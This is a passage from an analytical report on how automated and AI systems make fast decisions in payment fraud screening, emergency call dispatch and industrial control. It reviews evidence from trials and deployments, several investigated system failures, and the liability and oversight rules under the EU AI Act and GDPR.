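| Model | 772 (84.1%) |
| Both | 655 (71.4%) |
| Either | 782 (85.2%) |

If the dispatcher had to approve every alert, the service would recognise slightly fewer arrests than with no model. In practice, a dispatcher can ask the caller more questions after an alert and change their mind, but the trial failed to confirm this benefit. Dispatchers help more by filtering out false alarms, of which the model raised about 2,900 on these calls. Required approval therefore makes most sense when a needless action, such as closing a customer's account, is worse than a missed one. For cardiac arrests, it is better to let either the dispatcher or the model trigger a response.

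EEMUA 191 advises engineers to assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm at least once in 100 demands, however simple the task. That is too often for the refinery's safety function, which is allowed to fail at most once in 500 demands.

Pressure to work quickly can weaken supervision further. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Norwegian dispatchers said that a target of answering 90 percent of calls within ten seconds made them cut calls short and gave them less chance to consult colleagues. The interviews don't show how many errors the target caused. Adding an approval step without adding staff would increase the same pressure.

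People can instead set limits in advance and review outcomes afterwards, when they have time to think. This approach is more convincing for decisions due within seconds, even if a law also requires human oversight. But people can only set limits for dangers they foresee, and a review comes too late for the first customer or patient harmed. Reviewers also need recorded outcomes, which a bank soon has but a factory may lack for years.

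Emergency dispatch allows enough time to combine both approaches. A service could send an ambulance automatically after an alert and let the dispatcher recall it. The ambulance could then leave before the dispatcher decided whether to trust the software. In Copenhagen, this would have increased the number of urgent dispatches by at most 2.7 percent, but neither trial tested such a design.

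## What systems in daily use show

A system in daily use faces conditions that no trial fully reproduces, such as bad phone lines, overloaded servers and criminals who change their methods, but it usually lacks a comparison group. If a bank's losses fall by a tenth after it installs a new fraud model, the model may have caused the drop, or the thieves may have moved to another bank. The Copenhagen trial could isolate the effect of its alerts because dispatchers saw a random selection of them, but few services randomize alerts in normal operation.

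Most of the published figures also come from organisations that benefit from favourable results. A supplier is more likely to announce that it saved a customer 30 percent than to list the emergencies its software missed. A published success therefore shows that a system worked somewhere, but readers can infer very little from the lack of published failures.

### Fraud losses and refused payments

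UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, reported that criminals stole £1.17 billion through payment fraud in 2024. About £722 million of this was unauthorised, as when a thief uses a stolen card, and £451 million came from customers tricked into sending the money. Banks stopped another £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 67 pence of every pound that criminals tried to take this way.

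The figure for prevented fraud is the least certain because it may include legitimate payments. If a fifth of the blocked money, £290 million, had been legitimate, the banks would have stopped 62 percent of the attempted fraud. A bank that counted all its blocks as prevented fraud could improve its published record by refusing more legitimate payments.

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments, up from €3.5 billion a year earlier. In the United States, consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission for 2024. These totals are of little use for comparing the two regions' fraud screening, because the American figure covers scams of every kind and relies on reports from victims, while the European figure comes from reports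 that payment firms must file.

None of these totals shows how much AI contributed or how many legitimate payments banks refused. The European Union's regulation on instant transfers requires banks to report the share of transfers they reject because of sanctions, but not the share they reject for suspected fraud.

Card networks claim better results for their own products. Visa said in 2019 that its system scored a payment in about a millisecond and helped prevent about $25 billion of fraud a year. Mastercard said in 2024 that its newest model took less than 50 milliseconds and, in initial modelling, raised fraud detection by 20 percent on average. The speeds are plausible, since Abolfadl's much smaller system answered 99 percent of requests within 8 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

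The claim about detection is harder to interpret because a bank that used to catch 50 frauds out of 100 and now catches 60 could have achieved the same gain by lowering its threshold for flagging transactions. The gain is meaningful only if the false-positive rate did not rise. Mastercard also announced that generative AI had reduced false positives by "up to 200%" in one kind of check. False positives cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the company may have meant that the old system raised three times as many false alarms as the new one.

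### How many emergency call centres use AI

Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42 percent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure comes from the *State of AI in Public Safety* survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, published in December. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

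The 42 percent combines centres that run AI on live calls with centres that are only considering buying it, so it is a better measure of interest than of how much authority the software has. The respondents' confidence about their own jobs is an opinion. An earlier survey, which NENA ran with Carbyne, a company that sells AI to call centres, found increased openness to AI (*Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available*, 2025). It also reported rising system outages, which could take an AI tool down along with everything else.

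The US government's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (CISA, 2025) likewise presents AI as a decision-support tool that centres are introducing gradually. Some centres have gone further on less urgent calls. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that Snohomish and Kitsap, two counties near Seattle, recently began using AI agents to answer their non-emergency lines.

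### Duplicate crash calls in New Orleans

New Orleans lets an AI agent speak to some 911 callers before any person does. A single car crash can prompt dozens of calls, and the city's 911 agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), had about a third of its call-taking positions unfilled when it adopted the tool. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the agent may answer only when someone has already reported the crash, responders know about it, every call-taker is busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash.

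The agent then asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. If the caller says yes, the agent explains that the centre knows about the crash and asks callers who are involved or have more information to stay on the line. Others may hang up. The centre records and logs every call.

These fixed rules govern a very small decision, and the fallback is the wait the caller would have had anyway. The remaining danger is that a caller says yes and hangs up despite having something new to report, such as a second car hitting the first or an injured pedestrian nobody has reported.

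Outsiders cannot tell whether this ever happens. OPCD says its compliance team has heavily audited the tool, which has been in use since autumn 2023, but gives no results. The supplier, Carbyne, reports no error figures in *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, which claims that the tool handled more than 3,500 events in 90 days, reduced redundant calls among them by over 30 percent and got callers an answer up to 40 seconds sooner.

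Suppose each event was one call and 30 percent of them, or 1,050, ended without a person involved. Even if auditors had checked all 1,050 and found no missed emergencies, the true miss rate could still be almost 0.3 percent. At that rate, about 12 callers a year would hang up when they needed help. An audit of the calls since 2023 could set a much lower upper limit on that rate, and OPCD already has the recordings.

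OPCD announced the tool publicly when it adopted it, in *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First to Implement Carbyne's New Call Triage technology*. A newspaper still caused a scare in August 2026 by wrongly reporting that AI would replace the city's human call-takers. Karl Fasold, the agency's director, told reporters that letting AI handle other 911 calls could cost a life and that "we're never going to take that chance", according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). His written statement, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, was less absolute, ruling out other categories of call only until the agency can ensure that the tool works for them.

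### Medical calls in Seattle

Seattle gives its software less formal authority, but over more dangerous decisions. The Fire Department's dispatchers can transfer callers with minor medical problems to a nurse line in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR). Since December 2023, software from Corti, the company whose model Copenhagen tested, has monitored all the department's 911 medical calls and suggested on the dispatcher's screen which ones to transfer. The dispatcher may ignore a suggestion without penalty.

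A wrong suggestion causes a different kind of harm in Seattle than in Copenhagen. The Danish alerts prompted dispatchers to treat a case as more urgent, so following a false one usually led to a needless ambulance trip. Seattle's prompts are for a less urgent response, so a seriously ill person may wait for hours if a dispatcher follows a wrong one.

Corti said in 2024 that calls to the nurse line had risen by 50 percent, and the department's medical director credited the prompts. Beekman reported that a department spokesperson later corrected the increase to 32 percent. Neither number shows whether the additional transfers were right. If dispatchers used to transfer 1,000 calls a year and now transfer 1,320, judging the change requires knowing what happened to the 320 additional patients. If one in 100 of them had an emergency, the change would endanger about three people a year, too few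 for anyone to notice without following up each case.

The department could not follow them up because in 2022 it stopped tracking the arrival of ambulances ordered by the nurse line and exempted those ambulances from the city's time standards. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council in September 2026 that such calls "are now out of our system". KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) also reported that Scoggins acknowledged a gap in oversight.

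In 2022, before the live prompts began, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer. According to her estate's lawsuit, she died without receiving care. AMR settled the lawsuit in 2026. Legal experts quoted in EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026) said the confidential agreement limits what the public can learn from the case.

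In 2019, a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the Fire Department that using AI on medical calls carried equity risks and recommended precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. Almost nothing apparently came of those recommendations, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that the officer's memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the software until a public evaluation is complete.

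The concern about speech was reasonable. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five large companies and found that they got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers, compared with 19 percent for white speakers. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, and the study did not test Corti's software. But the only way a dispatch service can find out whether its own system has such a gap is to check errors separately for different groups of callers.

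The department's main answer is that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority", as assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman. Yet the experiments on automation bias give little reason to assume that a dispatcher will catch a wrong prompt. Lombard also said the department had been conservative with AI and would be open about it from now on. It had not told callers or the public about the prompts for more than two years, and as of May it had no figures on whether they helped patients. At the September hearing, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the software.

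That evaluation could use the differences in how often dispatchers transferred calls, which persisted although the medical director had hoped the prompts would reduce them. If calls reach whichever dispatcher is free, the patients of a dispatcher who transfers many calls should resemble those of one who transfers few. Comparing how the two groups of patients fared would show whether the additional transfers did harm, even without a randomised trial. The researchers would still need hospital records and ambulance arrival times.

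Seattle has been more open about a less risky product from the same company, an app that transcribes what paramedics and patients say to each other. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a six-month pilot of the app. Paramedics tell patients about the app, let them refuse it, and check the text before copying any of it into the medical record. As of June, the city had not reviewed the dispatch prompts under its surveillance ordinance, although they can affect whether an ambulance comes.

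### Factories and cooling plants

Few industrial firms have published results from AI that controls a running process without a person approving each command. One of the clearest cases is a Japanese chemical plant belonging to ENEOS Materials, formerly part of JSR. In early 2022, software from the automation company Yokogawa, trained by trial and error in a simulator, ran part of a distillation process there for 35 days.

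The software adjusted valves that experienced operators had set by hand because conventional controllers couldn't do so adequately. It had to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Its commands went through the plant's ordinary control system. ENEOS Materials adopted the software permanently after almost a year of use, and the companies reported that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control.

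Thirty-five days (840 hours) without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that dangerous failures happen less than once in 280 hours. A year without failure would raise this to about 2,900 hours, or four months, but the lowest safety integrity level requires 100,000 hours. The results are good evidence that the software can save steam, but something else still has to protect the plant.

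In 2018, Google let similar software control the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, a model in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. It discarded actions with low estimated confidence. The local control system then checked each command against limits that the operators had set. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, and if it failed, the cooling returned to its conventional rules. These safeguards are similar to the validator and fallback in the simulated plants, but Google used a specialised model instead of a language model.

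Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later found savings of about 9 and 13 percent in an experiment at two commercial sites. The buildings differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show why a firm shouldn't expect the best published figure at its own plant.

The Japanese plant could fall back on operators setting the valves by hand, and the data centres could return to their conventional rules. In their announcements, the companies concentrated on savings and did not report how often the local system rejected a command or an operator took over. Another plant could learn more about safety from those figures than from the energy saved.

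### What operators would have to publish

Outsiders could judge these systems much better if operators published a few routine measurements, each with the total number of decisions it refers to.

| Measurement | Payments | Emergency calls | Factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late answers | Share that miss the deadline, including at the busiest hour | Prompts that arrive after the dispatcher has decided | Commands that arrive too late for the control cycle |
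| Fallbacks used | Payments that the fallback decides | Calls that return to the human queue, and outages | Returns to conventional or manual control |
| Errors by group | Wrong refusals, by type of customer and payment | Under-triage, by language, accent and disability | Wrong commands, by operating mode |
| Overrides | Blocks that staff reverse | Prompts that dispatchers reject | Commands that operators cancel |
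| Near misses | Wrong transfers that staff stop or recover | Patients sent to a nurse who then need an ambulance | Interlocks that act after an AI command |

If dispatchers reject only 2 percent of prompts, the prompts may be excellent or the dispatchers may have stopped thinking about them. To show which is true, the operator would also have to publish patient outcomes for a random sample of accepted and rejected prompts.

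Measuring error rates by group requires larger samples than most audits use. If 5 percent of calls come from people with a particular accent, a random audit of 10,000 calls includes only about 500 of theirs. A measured error rate of 5 percent for this group could be off by about 2 percentage points either way, so the audit could easily miss a moderate gap. Auditors should check more calls from small groups than a random sample would include.

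Factories have the most to gain from reporting near misses. If the tolerated rate is one burst pipe per plant in 5,000 years, a hundred plants like Gould's refinery would together have one burst every 50 years on average. But if each plant's safety function has to act once in ten years, they would have ten near misses to report every year. Engineers could check whether the agent's commands contributed to any of these long before a pipe burst.

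Banks have good reason to keep thresholds and detection rules secret from criminals, but they can publish the share of honest customers they refuse without revealing either. A commercial objection is harder to answer, because the first firm to publish its errors will look worse than competitors that publish nothing. Voluntary reports will therefore probably continue to favour good news unless every firm has to count the same things in the same way.

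## What investigations of past failures found

After a serious failure, investigators can demand the logs, e-mails and test records that firms otherwise keep private. They did so after failures at two emergency services, a fuel depot and the share-trading firm Knight Capital. Knight is outside the three sectors, but its case shows how much money an automated system can lose before people stop it. The evidence for a fifth case, the freezing of bank accounts in Thailand, comes from official statements and news reports. None of the five cases involved an AI agent.

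### London's ambulances, 1992

At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched fully to a computer system that chose which ambulance to send to each call. Staff had used the system for months, but with paper copies of every call, and had overridden its choices when necessary. Now they had no paper copies and were supposed to send only the vehicles it proposed.

The computer's choices depended on accurate information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), this information was often wrong. The radio system had blind spots, crews under pressure missed the button that reported their status, and some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. As a result, the computer sometimes sent several ambulances to one patient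 or overlooked the nearest one.

Each mistake made further mistakes more likely. An ambulance sent needlessly was unavailable for the next call, so the program had to search further away for a vehicle, which took longer. Discrepancies produced error messages, unanswered messages produced more, and some scrolled off the screen before anyone dealt with them. At one point staff cleared the message queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. People rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and the average wait for a call to be answered peaked at around ten minutes. Yet the service carried fewer patients that day than on an average day that month.

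Staff used to correct many errors by radio. But managers had separated the people who allocated ambulances from the radio operators and told everyone to keep radio conversations to a minimum. The service returned to its earlier, partly manual method on the afternoon of the second day.

The inquiry concluded that the computer "did what it had been designed to do". It blamed the design, which needed nearly perfect information, and managers, who introduced everything at once on an impossible timetable. On launch day, 81 reported faults were still open, including two that the service had classed as severe. The inquiry found no direct evidence of the wilful misuse by crews that managers blamed, and considered it at most one cause among many. No coroner had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

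The system failed again on 4 November. A programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory every time the system sent out an ambulance, and after three weeks the memory ran out. The system froze shortly after 2 a.m., and the backup server did not take over. The developers had set up the backup for a paperless control room, but the service was using printers again, and nobody had tested the backup with them. Staff listened to the call recordings to check that they had not missed anyone, then carried on with paper. The night was quiet, so the failure caused little disruption.

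### BT's 999 service, 2023

In the United Kingdom, BT's call handlers answer 999 calls and connect them to the police, fire or ambulance service. BT's software must deliver each call to a handler, but it does not judge how urgent the call is. At 6:24 a.m. on 25 June 2023, an error in a configuration file began restarting handlers' computers whenever a call arrived, according to Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024). The system cut off some calls and put others back in the queue.

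BT could not find the cause and tried to switch to its backup system at 7:33. The instructions were poor and the team did not know the procedure, so the attempt failed and turned a partial fault into a total outage. BT got the backup working at 8:50, but the system had trouble handling the number of calls, and normal service did not return until 16:56. Nearly 14,000 call attempts by 12,392 callers failed. The emergency services confirmed no cases of serious harm.

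A failed switch can do more damage than the original fault. If the fault were blocking 30 percent of calls (an invented figure) and calls came in at a steady rate, the 77 minutes of total outage would block as many calls as the fault would in over four hours.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, blamed BT's lack of preparation. BT had no adequate warning system for such a fault, and its backup was too small for the demand it could reasonably have expected. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) adds that BT had not clearly defined and tested its procedures for identifying and handling such a failure.

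### The Buncefield explosion, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge froze while the tank kept filling. All three ordinary level alarms relied on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have closed the valves when the petrol got too high, but it was disabled.

By 5:37, petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed a cloud of vapour, and someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because the alarm also started a water pump that gave off a spark. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days, according to *Buncefield*, a report that Britain's major-hazard regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority) published in 2011 after the criminal trial.

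Tank 912 overflowed two and a half hours after its gauge reading froze, far longer than the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance allows for responding to an alarm. But the supervisors normally relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. The depot had only one screen for the gauges, and other windows hid the one for Tank 912, which was at or near the back of the stack.

Even if they had noticed, they would have had no quick way to stop the flow. The red "stop" button on the screen had never worked, and several supervisors didn't know this. To shut down that pipeline, they would have had to telephone another terminal or get someone to use a manual control on the neighbouring site.

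They also didn't know how fast the petrol was arriving. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told them. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, advises setting alarm levels so that operators have time to respond at the actual pumping rate. If the tank has room for another 275 cubic metres when the alarm sounds, they have 30 minutes at the lower rate but 18 at the higher one.

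The switch had failed because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the contractor's staff had not fitted one. They thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and the supplier had not explained what it was for.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called the contractor, but nobody established the cause, and the manager in charge of operations did not know how often it happened. Whenever the gauge stuck during filling, the switch was the only automatic protection against an overflow. The switch was physically separate from the gauge, as a safety function should be from ordinary controls, but the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers failed to check either properly.

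The gauge system could also raise an alarm if the petrol level did not move as an operator had said it would. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, nobody appears to have set up this function correctly for Tank 912.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes, 2012

Knight's trading software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had traded the right number of shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its eight servers kept sending orders after it had traded enough shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why.

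A technician had installed new software on only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once turned this function on, so orders meant for the new software started the old function on the eighth server. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that the function relied on to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

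The system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool lagged, did not show the limits and could not block orders. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function on those too.

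Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to an automatic stop. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have ended the trading in about a second, without anyone having to find the cause. It might also have stopped some legitimate trading, since the account held positions from several sources.

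The SEC blamed the loss partly on the technician's mistake, but it also criticised Knight for having no second person check the installation, no comparison of the orders leaving the system with those entering it, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 after mistakenly using test data in live trading, but had fixed only that specific problem. Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings, so no court tested them.

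### Frozen bank accounts in Thailand, 2025

Thai fraud victims take an average of 18 hours to realise what has happened, but the stolen money is gone in three minutes, according to the central bank's governor in The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams* (2025). Criminals move it through "mule" accounts, often in other people's names. To recover more of it, police and banks widened their tracing to accounts that had received money from mule accounts, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). This could also affect a shopkeeper who unknowingly sold something to a criminal.

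Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September 2025, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Officials said this was not a significant increase. But Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reports that shop owners and street vendors complained that weekend that banks had frozen their accounts without warning, and that long queues formed at cash machines. The central bank later attributed that month's unusual cash withdrawals to fear of freezes, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026), so the policy also affected people whose accounts had not been frozen.

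Innocent customers had to wait three to seven days for banks to lift a suspension. After the complaints, the central bank told banks to do so within four hours, or one working day at most. In The Star's *Thailand's Digital Economy and Society Ministry explains money trail suspension* (2025), the ministry said banks were suspending only the suspicious sum, not the whole account. A separate fault added to the confusion on 1 September, when some banks failed to update the day's transactions and so showed some customers outdated balances, according to Bangkok Post's *BoT to fix funds freeze steps after glitches* (2025).

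It is unclear how many of the suspended customers were innocent. Officials reviewed just over 100 cases and released only 11, because most of the others had a direct link to the stolen money, though an honest shopkeeper may have such a link too. Of more than 1,300 people who asked the ministry's centre for help, only 300 gave enough information, and about 10 percent of those 300 got their accounts unblocked. All these figures come from the authorities responsible for the policy, so they are weaker evidence than the findings of an independent inquiry.

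Thailand continued its crackdown and closed more than 351,000 mule accounts between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). A 1 percent error rate would mean about 3,500 mistaken closures. Officials still warned that new measures might affect innocent people (Thairath, 2026).

### Causes the cases have in common

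In three of the cases, the first sign of trouble came more than an hour before the worst of the harm began.

| Case | First sign that day | Worst harm begins | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 6:24, computers restart | 7:33, total outage | 69 minutes |
| Buncefield | 3:05, gauge freezes | 5:37, tank overflows | 152 minutes |
| Knight | 8:01, first warning e-mail | 9:30, market opens | 89 minutes |

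Nobody at Knight could have kept up with 1,500 trades a second, but someone who understood the e-mails could have prevented them before the market opened. Even when a system must decide within seconds, people may have more time than that to prevent a failure.

The next table compares four causes. A dash means that the published accounts give no clear example.

| Cause | London | BT | Buncefield | Knight | Thailand |
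|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated data | Vehicle positions | – | Frozen gauge | Delayed monitoring | Outdated balances |
| Untested backup or repair | Backup server | Switch to the backup | Overfill switch not checked after tests | Removal of new software | – |
| Protection not independent | – | – | Three alarms on one gauge | – | – |
| No quick way to stop or undo the harm | Over a day to return to the old method | Over two hours to get the backup working | "Stop" button never worked | No automatic halt | Days to lift a suspension |

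All five cases lacked a quick way to stop or undo the harm, but this is partly because failures that do less harm are less likely to be investigated closely. If Knight had disconnected its system within a minute, it might have lost about $10 million. The year before, it had lost nearly $7.5 million, which the SEC's order covers in only a paragraph. A bank that wrongly refuses a single payment will probably never face an inquiry.

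Accident reports are therefore good evidence of how a failure happened, but not of how much each weakness raises the risk. An untested backup or repair played a part in four of these five cases. If four-fifths of all similar systems have the same weakness, the cases are no evidence that it makes failure more likely. If only a fifth do, and the five cases are typical, systems with the weakness fail 16 times as often as those without it. Nobody can tell which figure is closer without also inspecting systems that haven't failed.

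Investigators also know the outcome, which makes earlier warnings look more obvious. Staff who received ninety-seven e-mails about one fault that morning may have found them much harder to notice among their other automatic messages.

### Which lessons apply to learned systems

A more capable model would still have sent the wrong ambulance if it had received the wrong positions, just as the models that Taukoor and colleagues tested could not judge a command without data on the machine's state. Rejecting old readings would help with a delayed message, but detecting a gauge that keeps sending the same wrong value requires a second source of information. At 550 cubic metres an hour, ten minutes of pumping would add about 1.5 percent of Tank 912's capacity, so a program could have detected that the gauge reading was not rising. It would have needed flow readings that Buncefield's supervisors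 didn't have, and a way to account for petrol leaving the tank at the same time.

Limits on the total effect of a system's actions, such as a cap on how many accounts an agent may block in an hour, also apply to AI agents because they work whatever the cause of the fault. They would not catch wrong decisions made steadily but too slowly to reach the limit.

Manual backups may be harder to maintain once an agent has taken over. London's staff could return to paper in the middle of the night because they had been using a partly paper-based method until the system froze. After years of relying on an agent, a dispatch centre would need regular drills to keep its staff able to work on paper.

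Learned systems differ most from the systems in these failures in how hard it is to find and remove the cause. The investigators could point to a missing padlock, a few lines of code and a server with the wrong software. According to the SEC, retesting Knight's old function in 2005 could have revealed that it no longer stopped when an order was complete. A similar test of a learned model shows only how it handles the tested cases, and retraining it to correct one mistake may change its other decisions.

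A learned model can also fail without any visible disruption. In London and at BT, staff could see screens freezing and calls dropping. A model that starts to miss an extra one in every 20 strokes will still respond just as quickly, and the service may find out only when it compares the model's decisions with hospital diagnoses.

An investigator would also need more detailed records, because a language model may respond differently to the same request each time. The firm would have to record the exact information and instructions the agent received, the model version, and every action the agent took. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the model, the data or the firm's instructions caused the harm.

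## Who answers for a wrong automated decision

An investigation can establish what went wrong without deciding who must put it right. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million for the failure of its 999 service, but the money went to the Treasury, not to the callers who could not get through. It therefore helps to ask separately who had to prevent the error, who compensates the victim, whom the state may punish, and who must explain the decision.

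The software itself cannot be held responsible for a wrong decision. Air Canada's chatbot once gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. A court would probably treat an agent that wrongly blocks a bank account the same way, and assign responsibility to the firm that used it, the firm that made it or the people who worked with it.

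### What the EU's AI Act covers, and from when

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. It also includes credit scoring, but not AI used to detect financial fraud. The duties therefore apply to a model that only advises a dispatcher but not to a fraud-detection model that can freeze someone's salary.

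Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the fraud exception applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. Software that analyses emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition is high-risk, but software that only transcribes them is not. Having a person make the final decision does not change a system's classification, so Seattle's argument that the dispatcher keeps ultimate authority would not help in the EU. A supplier also cannot avoid the duties by splitting an agent into modules that each look harmless, because the draft treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

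The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table follows the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws.

| System | Does the AI Act treat it as high-risk? | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening of payments | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness | – |
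| Emergency-call triage and dispatch | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of other regulated products, such as lifts, that need outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | Yes, but the duties will come through the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

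Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public ambulance service could install a triage system in November 2027 and use it for almost three years before the duties apply. Replacing the model behind an AI agent may count as a significant change, which would end the exemption.

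### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not require a person to approve each decision. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias. These measures only have to be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy. A dispatch service could probably comply by letting software send an ambulance at once and a dispatcher recall it.

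However, knowing about automation bias does not necessarily prevent it, and a stop button helps only if someone can press it in time. A commenter on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission forum, points out that most software can record that a person overrode a decision, but far less of it can show that the decision was still reversible at that moment. For example, software may record an override that came after the money had left the account, too late to stop the payment.

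The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the supplier must state in the instructions. It sets no maximum rate of under-triage and no failure limits like those of the safety integrity levels. If a supplier declared that its software underestimates the urgency of 8 percent of calls, the authorities would have to decide whether that was appropriate.

For most of these duties, a firm that commits a breach can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for smaller firms. Each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. Victims must seek compensation under other laws.

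### A blocked salary payment

Suppose an employer pays a salary of €2,000 by instant transfer. A fraud model at the employee's bank flags the payment and freezes the account for five days. The rent payment fails, and the landlord charges a €40 late fee.

No EU law limits how many honest payments a bank may block. The Payment Services Directive of 2015 makes a bank liable for the charges and interest that result from carrying out a payment late, unless another law obliged it to hold the money. The employee might recover the €40, but any claim for distress or a lost tenancy would depend on national contract law or data protection law.

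In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable for losses it causes by failing to make a transfer a customer properly ordered. The account's terms can limit this duty, and a bank that made an honest mistake owes only the customer's proven losses.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a right to human review. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Freezing a salary probably has such an effect, but declining a card payment for a cup of coffee probably doesn't. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly agrees. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the customer may demand that a person review the case and may contest the decision.

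This right suits short deadlines because the bank can act within ten seconds and have a person review the decision later. But the GDPR generally gives a firm up to a month to respond to such a request, far longer than Thailand's central bank allows for lifting a mistaken suspension.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly. In 2023 it ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, a supplier of fraud scores might be the one making the decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a firm used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. The fast explanations in Abolfadl's fraud system would therefore also need to be correct.

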